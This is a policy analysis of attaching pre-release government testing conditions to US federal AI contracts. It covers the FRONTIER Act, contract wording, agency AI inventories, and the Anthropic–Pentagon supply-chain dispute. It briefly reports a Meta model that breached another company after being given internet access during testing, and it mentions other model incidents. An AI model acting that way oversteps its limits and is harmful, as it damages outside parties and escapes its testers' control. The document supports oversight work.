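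A contract condition would cover some suppliers that are too small for any of these rules. For example, a start-up with $30 million in revenue might sell an agency a specialised hacking model built with a tenth of the computing in the 10²⁶ threshold. The start-up would not count as a frontier developer in California or under the federal bill, but a contract condition could still cover it if the agency based the condition on the product's abilities instead of the same computing threshold.

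Another weakness of computing thresholds is that they measure how much computing a developer used to train a model, not what the model can do. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Commerce official would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Congress would have to pass another law to cover models below the thresholds, even if officials had evidence that those models were dangerous.

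A lower threshold would cover more companies immediately. In October 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks argued that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A start-up below the threshold now could cross it later as computing gets cheaper. Adding a revenue or spending test to the computing threshold, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do, answers much of this objection.

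The two approaches could work together, though the federal bill would complicate this by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors had SB 53 and the RAISE Act in mind. The bill would not affect state purchasing rules, so a state that wanted more than the federal minimum could still attach a testing condition to its own AI purchases. Those could include OneGov orders, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's new terms are open to state governments.

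The bill could make a pass-or-fail condition riskier for federal agencies. It would allow any federal body to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. If an agency cancelled a contract because a test had found such a risk, the developer might argue that the agency had restricted the model without the required order. The agency could answer that declining to buy a model does not restrict it. A condition that only required developers to give testers access would avoid this argument.

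None of this is law yet. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

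### Whether these are the right companies

The case for a contract condition is that very few companies can build a frontier model, and most of the American ones sell to the government. The three highest-ranked models in November came from OneGov suppliers. A condition on those suppliers would cover the developers most likely to be the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, without burdening hundreds of small companies. It could also reach Amazon and Nvidia, which have no announced testing agreements.

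Past incidents give this view some support. Subramanyam wanted the containment language because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that most of the attention to misbehaving models had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. A OneGov condition would cover both companies.

But the same report described a similar incident at Meta, in which a contractor gave a model internet access during testing and the model breached another company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that, unlike other leading laboratories, Meta had not needed to pause any work over safety. This could mean that Meta's models were less worrying or that its standards for pausing were lower. An outside test before release would help show which is true, but Meta is the large American developer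 that a contract condition is least likely to reach.

Counts of known incidents are also a poor way to compare companies, because they depend on who looks for problems and who reports them. Outsiders have examined OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than most of their rivals. A developer with no outside testers could have a clean record because nobody had checked.

The condition's coverage could also get worse over time, because developers that object to testing can give up their federal sales or decide never to start selling to the government. Those that stay would mostly be the ones willing to be tested anyway. A demanding condition would push more companies out, especially those that expect to fail. A size rule would still apply to developers that turn down government customers, and they could avoid it only by staying small or keeping out of the American market.

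## Which models and uses a condition would cover

A developer that sells to the government could still keep most of its models from federal testers, depending on what the condition covers. Agencies buy products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Government, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government. A condition could cover the product alone, the model behind it wherever the company sells it, or every frontier model the company builds.

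### Products and the models behind them

A model is a set of trained parameters that turns a prompt into an answer. A product combines one or more models with software that manages accounts, searches files and blocks some requests. OpenAI can therefore switch ChatGPT Enterprise to a newer model without changing the product's name, price or contract. A developer usually also has models that aren't in any government product, such as one it is still testing or one that only its own staff use.

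Most of the deals name a product or brand but not a specific model. In August 2025 OpenAI promised agencies "our leading frontier models" through ChatGPT Enterprise. It named two features, Deep Research and Advanced Voice Mode, but no model. According to GSA, the September 2026 agreement applies its discount to all "ChatGPT models", including those on servers with FedRAMP security approval. A model that OpenAI releases in 2028 would presumably get the same discount.

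Carahsoft limited Anthropic's 2025 offer to Haiku and Sonnet, but Anthropic reuses those names for each new generation. Its 2026 terms cover Claude models in general. Google's offer covers a bundle of tools under the Gemini name. GSA announced the xAI deal as access to two specific models, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast.

The Defense Department's notices for its 2025 awards name no models, but Anthropic named Claude Gov and Claude for Enterprise in its announcement. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so each prototype Anthropic fine-tuned on the department's data would be a model that no other customer has.

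### How new versions enter a running contract

Because the contract is for a product, agencies usually get new models as updates without buying anything, though not always quickly. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), complains that slow purchasing and security reviews often leave agencies with outdated technology.

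GSA's first draft of its AI clause would have required suppliers to keep the old model running alongside a major new version for at least 30 days, as the consultancy Winvale explained. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts to do so. Zava still recommends this overlap to private buyers, because it gives them something to test as well as a warning that a model is going away. The final clause also overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier therefore could not avoid the notice rules by citing a standard term that lets it change models at any time.

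A condition that required testing only at signing would soon be out of date. OpenAI's current agreement runs for 27 months. If the company replaced its main model every three months, a test at signing would cover only the first of nine models.

GSA's clause requires a supplier to send a notice after a material change to a model, and that notice could trigger new tests. But the supplier owes the notice only when the change makes the model more biased, less accurate or less well guarded. An update that made the model much better at breaking into computer systems but left its safeguards alone would not require a notice. A testing condition would need its own trigger, such as any new model or any large gain on a cyber benchmark.

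### One release under three wordings

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows how much the condition's wording matters. Google announced it on 28 October as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, Google gave access only to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). On 10 November, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

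Two more dates are needed to complete the example, and both are invented. Suppose that Google's staff began using Carbon in their own work on 1 September, and that Google adds it to Gemini for Government on 10 January 2027. Suppose also that GSA had put one of these conditions into Google's OneGov agreement:

- **Product wording:** Google must let CAISI test the product before agencies use it, and again before it adds a new model.
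- **Model wording:** Google may put a model into the product only if CAISI had access to it before Google first offered it to any customer.
- **Company wording:** Google must let CAISI test every frontier model it builds before its own staff start using the model in their work.

| Stage | Date | Product wording | Model wording | Company wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's staff use Carbon | 1 September 2026 (invented) | No test | No test | Test due |
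| Selected defenders get access | 28 October 2026 | No test | Test due | Already tested |
| Public release | 10 November 2026 | No test | Already tested | Already tested |
| Agencies get access | 10 January 2027 (invented) | Test due | Already tested | Already tested |

Under the product wording, CAISI would get Carbon two months after its public release. By then, a bad result could only keep the model out of agencies.

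The model wording moves the test to before 28 October, but Google would have to comply only if it wanted to sell Carbon to agencies. It could skip the test without breaching anything, and would face a problem only in January, when it tried to add Carbon. It could also decide never to add it. A developer would be most tempted to do that with a specialised model that it expects few federal customers to buy.

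Without the phrase "before Google first offered it to any customer", the model wording would let Google wait until January to submit Carbon, as the product wording does. The test would still be more useful, because CAISI could examine the model itself, not just the government's version of it.

Only the company wording would require a test while Carbon was still inside Google, about eight weeks before any outsider could use it. It would also cover a model that Google decided not to release. The drafters would have to define "frontier model" and decide when a model counts as built, since developers train many experimental versions. CAISI would have far more to test.

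Google may have submitted Carbon earlier than the product wording would have required. TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Google said in October the model was in the US government's voluntary process for testing before release. If that was the process under Trump's June order, which allows the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get a model, the government could have had Carbon from as early as 28 September. The product wording would then have legally required a test that Google had already agreed to, with a deadline more than three months later.

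### What a product condition misses

A product condition would leave Carbon untested for as long as only Google's staff had access to it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could do damage while employees are testing it. Meta's model breached another company during testing, so a check at the point of sale could have come too late to prevent it.

Limited releases are a worse gap, since developers often restrict a model because of what it can do. Google told customers that it wanted to gather feedback and improve Carbon's guardrails before a broad release. Most customers, probably including most agencies, could not yet use the model. Franzen reported that Artificial Analysis already ranked it first on its index with 59 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

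Some governments may get restricted models without a purchase that the condition covers. Through Fairwind, Google lets governments and businesses it trusts use a cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, a tool for finding and fixing software flaws, according to GadgetBond's *What is Google's Fairwind Program?* (2026). A US agency that joined Fairwind would use the cyber model outside OneGov, so a condition in Google's OneGov agreement would not apply. OpenAI sells its equivalent tools, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, under its OneGov agreement, so the same condition would cover them.

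A product condition also leaves out consumer versions. The free version of a chatbot may have different filters, tools and instructions from the one an agency buys, and many more people use it. A developer might make the government version stricter to protect agency data, or looser because the customer wants fewer refusals. In his January order, Hegseth asked for military models without usage limits beyond those set by law, which pushes developers toward fewer refusals.

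### When a test of the government version applies to the public one

A government version and a public one often share a base model, so a test of one can be evidence about the other. How good the evidence is depends on what the developer changed.

If the government and public versions of a model differ only in their filters and instructions, they have the same underlying abilities, even if the government version runs on separate servers. A test showing that the government version can plan a cyberattack would therefore also apply to the public version, unless the public version's safeguards block the request. If the government version refuses, that would not show that the public version also refuses, because the refusal may come from a filter that the public version lacks.

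If the developer fine-tuned the government version, even its abilities may differ from the consumer version's. Training on defense data could add knowledge that the consumer version lacks. And if the two versions use different models, as when the $1 Claude offer left out Opus, testing one may reveal little about the other.

Safeguards also make a good result hard to interpret. Suppose testers ask a government chatbot 100 questions about exploiting software flaws, and it refuses 70 and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. The testers know that the base model can answer at least 24 of the questions, so a public version with the same parameters probably can too. They do not know how it would have done on the 70 it refused. If the developer then switches off the safeguards and the model gets 80 right, the testers have a much better measure of its ability, but this second run does not show how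 often the government or public version would refuse.

Developers make the same distinction in their own tests. TrustList reports that Google tested Carbon's cybersecurity abilities without guardrails, and that the model scored 88.2% on the SEC-bench Pro benchmark and 54.8% on the ExploitGym benchmark. A customer who ran into the guardrails would probably get less out of the model than those scores suggest.

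A condition could therefore require one test of the base model without safeguards, plus a shorter test of the safeguards on each product that uses it. The developer would have to tell the government which of its products share that base, which the published terms of the deals do not require. OpenAI promised in 2025 that "the same safeguards" as in its commercial product would apply to federal use, but it was referring to its rule against training models on customers' business data. The promise therefore does not establish whether the federal and commercial versions refuse the same requests.

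### Models bought through another company

Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude before GSA or the Defense Department made its 2025 deal with Anthropic. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic first entered those agencies through Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025 Anthropic said its earliest federal deployments had begun more than a year before, so a testing condition in the 2025 deals would have come at least a year after the government started using the model.

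Amazon's infrastructure also ran the Claude Gov models. Palantir built Claude into the software that defense and intelligence staff used on classified networks. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Claude, through its Palantir contract, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An officer using such a system deals with Palantir's software, which may run on another company's servers and use a third company's model.

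In this kind of sale, a broadly worded condition can cover no models at all. GSA's March draft defined the contractor as the company that contracts directly with GSA. If a condition covered "every frontier model the contractor builds" and the contractor was Carahsoft, it would cover nothing, because Carahsoft builds none. The condition would have to refer to the developer of any model in the product, and Carahsoft or Palantir would then be promising access that only Anthropic can give.

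The model wording works better with intermediaries. Palantir cannot make Anthropic submit its next model, but it can refuse to put an untested model in its platform. Developers that wanted to sell through Palantir would then have a reason to get their models tested. The product wording is even easier to meet, since Palantir controls its own product, but testers would see the model only as Palantir had set it up.

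One cloud contract can give an agency access to many models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer other developers' models alongside their own, and agencies can buy OpenAI's models through supported cloud marketplaces under the 2026 agreement. If an agency's cloud contract includes 40 models and its staff use two, a condition on every model offered would require 40 tests, and the cloud company might respond by dropping the smaller developers. A condition on only the models in use would require two tests, but the agency would have to wait for another test before trying a third model. Either condition could reach a developer such as Mistral, which has no known federal deal of its own, if the cloud company offered Mistral's models.

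Agencies also get models inside ordinary software. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, so an agency that has never ordered ChatGPT may use OpenAI's technology every day. A condition that covers only products sold as AI would miss such use. GSA's clause covers office software with built-in AI unless the agency leaves the AI function unused.

The government can also act against a developer through all of these routes at once. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, regardless of who had sold it, with a six-month phase-out. GSA could remove Claude only from the Schedule, the USAi platform and OneGov, which it ran itself. A testing condition would reach as far as Trump's order only if the government also put it in the cloud and integrator contracts.

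### What the federal inventories count

Agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, and these lists are the best public record of where a condition would apply. OMB published the 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most (447), followed by NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). These five agencies reported just over half the total.

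About half of the listed uses (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the others were in development or being acquired, and FedScoop reports that about 9% of all entries were retired.

Government Executive reports that the number of reported AI uses rose 105% from 2024, while Brookings, which counts 41 agencies, puts the rise at 69%. Government Executive started from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130, probably because agencies added entries after an early count. Some of the growth also reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that this was due to changed reporting requirements, not a major change in how much AI the agency used.

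Few entries in the inventory name the products in the 2025 deals. Government Executive counted 102 uses of a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Claude, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. These uses make up less than 4% of the inventory.

Agencies can use chatbots widely while reporting few uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common kinds of commercial AI use collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. An agency where 20,000 people draft letters with ChatGPT can report that once. Ueland said that more than three-quarters of the 24 large agencies covered by the CFO Act, a financial management law, had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. That means at least 180,000 people had access, though he did not say how many used it.

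The separate lists of everyday uses are less detailed. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a small commission that rules on workplace safety disputes, lists each kind of use with a yes or no, a product and a size band. For image editing, the commission answered yes and named Microsoft 365 apps, with a band of 1–100. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to a similar list with estimated licence counts. Neither the size bands nor the licence counts show how heavily employees use the tools.

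### What the inventories leave out

The biggest omission is defense, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories. GAO, Congress's audit office, therefore left the Defense Department out when it reviewed the inventories of agencies that use generative AI. Other agencies can also leave out AI in national security systems. As a result, the inventory does not include GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million people had used by the spring of 2026, or the use of Claude through Palantir.

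Agencies can also leave most basic and applied research out of the inventory and withhold entries that the law lets them keep from the public. According to Brookings, the inventory omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, put into use. Congress and the courts can buy through OneGov, but the reporting rules cover only executive agencies.

Press reports fill some of the gaps. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, published when Trump issued his February order, lists two Energy Department laboratories, the Office of Personnel Management and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory among the places that were using or trying Claude. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used it to help plan a Mars rover's drive.

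The form's most serious gap for a testing condition is that it has no field for the model or its version. OMB asks for the vendor's name, but an entry that names Microsoft does not show whether Microsoft or OpenAI made the model behind the product, and one that names a contractor may not show that a frontier developer's AI is involved. According to Brookings, most 2025 entries do not indicate whether the agency or a contractor developed the system. GSA therefore could not use the inventory to work out in advance how many federal uses a condition on underlying models would affect. If OMB added a field for the model and its version, GSA could at least make an estimate for civilian agencies.

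The inventory does separate uses by risk, which suggests another way to limit a condition. A use is "high-impact" if AI is the principal basis for certain important decisions or actions. Agencies listed 445 such uses, about 12% of the total, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. For those already in full operation, OMB asks whether the agency tested the system beforehand. Brookings found that more than 85% of these entries lack some of the required risk-management information.

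High-impact status is a poor guide to which models need testing for dangerous abilities, because it depends on how a decision affects people. A system that summarises patients' medical records may qualify, while OMB lists writing code and managing cybersecurity controls as everyday uses. A condition limited to high-impact uses would leave out coding and cybersecurity work unless an agency classed it as high-impact, even though a model's skill at finding software flaws matters most in that work. The same model may also be used for both medical summaries and coding.

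## Whether the deals give the government enough leverage

A developer that dislikes a testing condition can weigh the cost of complying against what it would lose by refusing. The contracts would be a very small part of that loss. Most of it would come from lost business with other customers and from anything else the government did in response. Anthropic experienced this in 2026, when it refused a different contract term.

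### What the contracts are worth

OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no federal income to lose under the $1 offers. If 100 agencies had ordered ChatGPT Enterprise in 2025, OpenAI would have collected $100 for the basic subscriptions.

The defense awards look far larger, but a $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate, the award at its maximum would supply about 0.15% of the company's $68 billion in annual revenue, or roughly 13 hours of sales. The $2 million that the department committed at signing equals about 15 minutes of sales.

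OpenAI's share is probably a little larger. In November 2025, Altman said he expected the company to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. $100 million would be at most 0.5% of that year-old figure, and a smaller share if revenue has grown since.

Metered pricing puts somewhat more revenue at stake. If each of the 3.5 million federal employees GSA counts as having access to AI tools used $20 of Claude a month at list price, and Anthropic took 40% off, the company would receive about $500 million a year, or 0.7% of its revenue. Programmers who run coding agents all day could use many times $20 a month, but most employees would probably use less.

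State and local sales could be worth more. The same use by all 23 million public employees whom OpenAI counts as eligible would be worth about $3.3 billion a year at Anthropic's discount, or close to 5% of its revenue. But a developer that lost its OneGov agreement could still sell to states directly, so GSA could not cut off most of that revenue.

### What a developer could lose elsewhere

Anthropic told a federal court that the full set of measures the government took against it in February and March 2026 would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other defense-related clients by 50 to 100%. It also said its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would be 30 times the most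 the defense award could pay in a year.

The difference comes from companies that buy Claude and also work for the government. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic also says the episode damaged its reputation ahead of its planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

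Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, although the government offered no evidence to dispute it. The estimate also assumed that Anthropic would lose all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors. A company that lost only a OneGov listing, or only a defense award, would lose much less.

Events since then support the smaller figure for a narrow exclusion. The Defense Department has kept Anthropic out of its contracts since March, yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Sales might have grown faster without the exclusion, but losing the Defense Department alone did not cripple the company. The broader measures were in force for only four weeks, so their effect over a year is unknown.

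### Tillipman's case that contractors stay

Tillipman argues that contractors rarely stop selling to the government, even when they lobby, protest and sue over its terms. Her examples include the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, which industry fought without abandoning defense work, and the Trump administration's 2025 requirement that contractors certify they do not run certain diversity programmes. That requirement led to lawsuits over what the government may demand as a condition of federal business.

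Tillipman argues that the government has power no ordinary customer can match, because it is the largest buyer and also writes the rules and decides who may sell. She adds that every other frontier developer watched what happened to Anthropic.

Her examples come mostly from companies that depend on federal work. A shipbuilder that makes submarines for the Navy has no other buyer if it objects to a cybersecurity rule. A frontier developer with less than 1% of its revenue at stake can afford to refuse, if the contract is all it would lose. The argument fits Carahsoft and Palantir better, since both rely heavily on government customers.

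But the frontier developers have mostly behaved as Tillipman predicts. OpenAI announced its new defense agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the companies that joined it on the classified networks accepted lawful-use terms too. Some OpenAI and Google employees, however, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

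Anthropic is the hard case for her argument, because it refused a term knowing that it would probably lose its defense business.

### How Anthropic came to refuse

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

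These restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the department gave Anthropic the $200 million award and, after an 18-month review, a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The department objected on practical grounds as well as on principle. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which he thought would give a supplier a role in approving operations. He also cited questions an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Amodei told the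 department before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from department partners. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

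The next afternoon, Trump issued his government-wide order to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. GSA removed Claude from its platforms, and other agencies followed within days. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor.

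In early March the department issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the laws. The administration then took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. GSA restored Anthropic on 3 April.

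In the other case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war. Anthropic was therefore barred from defense contracts but free to work with other agencies, the trade publication MeriTalk explained.

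### What the two courts allowed

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper notice or chance to respond. She also found that the designation before her violated the law the government had relied on to make it.

That law, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do so. She pointed out that Michael had told Anthropic by email the day after the designation that a deal was "very close". In April the government was also discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were already deploying it.

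On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion read the law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition depends on what the company does.

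The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and would have done so whatever the company thought about AI regulation. The majority also held that the department could give notice after the exclusion because it had to act quickly.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, and did not believe Congress meant it to reach a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Hegseth celebrating the ruling and a department spokesman calling it complete validation. The ruling was narrower, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law. The majority said it had no quarrel with Lin's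 conclusions about the 2010 law.

The table shows how far each court let the government go in response to Anthropic's refusal.

| Government's response | District court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The department stops buying Claude | Allowed | Not in dispute |
| The department excludes Claude from its systems, including as part of a contractor's product | Unlawful under the 2010 law | Lawful under the 2018 law |
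| Every federal agency stops using Claude on the president's order | Unlawful | Not decided |
| Defense contractors must end unrelated business with Anthropic | Unlawful | Not decided |

Both courts thus left the government free to stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) likewise distinguishes the department's freedom to stop buying from the wider measures, which Lin's final order permanently blocks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, agrees that a company may criticise the department and decline its business. But he faults Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

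On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's decision.

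### Who the deals covered during the dispute

On 26 February, a testing condition in both sets of deals would have bound Anthropic through OneGov and through its defense award. A few days later it would no longer have bound the company through either, because the government had removed Anthropic from the group of developers the condition covered.

The gap in coverage would have come at a bad time. Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities later prompted Carson's letter, on 7 April, four days after GSA restored the company. Anthropic was presumably finishing the model while no OneGov condition would have applied.

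Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave some government partners access. Its testing agreement with CAISI also remained in effect. These arrangements continued when the sales stopped because they did not depend on a sale.

If the government had replaced the voluntary testing agreements with a contract clause, Anthropic's duty to submit models would have ended on the day the government cut it off. Drafters of a testing condition could avoid this by keeping the voluntary agreements in force alongside it. They could also extend the duty for a year after a contract ends, though a company that has just lost its federal business might well challenge that in court.

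Anthropic accepted exclusion from defense work rather than drop two restrictions, but it sued to stay in the federal market and signed its new OneGov agreement in October. This is roughly what Tillipman would expect, except that Anthropic never gave way on the disputed term.

Cutting off a developer also burdens the government. The department gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Agencies that had just removed Claude could order it again within weeks of Trump's announcement that the government would never do business with Anthropic. A developer with a model that agencies want might reasonably expect a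 ban to be temporary, which would weaken the threat of one.

The government also has powers beyond purchasing. Constantin reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and that developers in India lost access overnight. Losing foreign customers could cost a developer far more than losing a OneGov agreement.

### Why refusing a testing term would be different

The Anthropic dispute was about what the military could do with a model. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits on use would contradict its "deeply held values", but it made no such objection to testing. According to its undisputed evidence, the department and outside cloud providers ran security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for use. They gave the model prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models.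 Anthropic neither ran nor supervised this work.

That is more government testing than the published terms of the 2025 awards mention. The testing was meant to decide whether the department could rely on a model it had already chosen, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would react to a term requiring access to every model before public release. But the company already gives CAISI some early access voluntarily, so a clause that only made this access compulsory would probably not lead to another refusal.

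A developer would be more likely to refuse a testing condition if the test could delay a release, because a delay affects all of its customers. At an annual rate of $68 billion, Anthropic has sales of about $5.7 billion a month. If a 30-day wait for federal testers cost it 2% of one month's sales, it would lose about $113 million, more than the defense award could pay in a year. The award alone would not justify the wait, but a developer might still accept it to protect its other federal business or to avoid a stricter law.

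The government's threat to use another supplier would also be weaker for a testing condition than it was for the lawful-use term. When Anthropic refused that term, its rivals accepted it, so the Defense Department could still get what it wanted. If Anthropic refused testing, the department could buy from OpenAI, whose models CAISI already tests, but the government would still know nothing about Anthropic's next model, which the condition was meant to test. Replacing a developer is less useful when its models matter more to national security.

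Other developers may not face a penalty as large as Anthropic's either. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and that it would plausibly have made a quiet deal with the company afterwards. A developer that declined a testing clause without arguing publicly might lose only the sale.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves open a harsher response to defense suppliers that refuse testing. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the department could threaten to exclude a developer for refusing any term the department considered essential, including testing. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to shape how Claude behaves, and that reasoning may not cover a developer that only keeps its unreleased models private, because it has not changed how any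 product works. The department could reply that it cannot rule out tampering in a model it has not been allowed to test.

A developer could comply fully with a testing condition and still lose its contracts if officials distrust it enough to doubt their own test results. In court, the government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, and argued instead that the company might hide a flaw in a new version. Lin answered that the Defense Department tests every version before using it. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department could not be expected to keep using an old version forever, and that Anthropic influences each new one through training.
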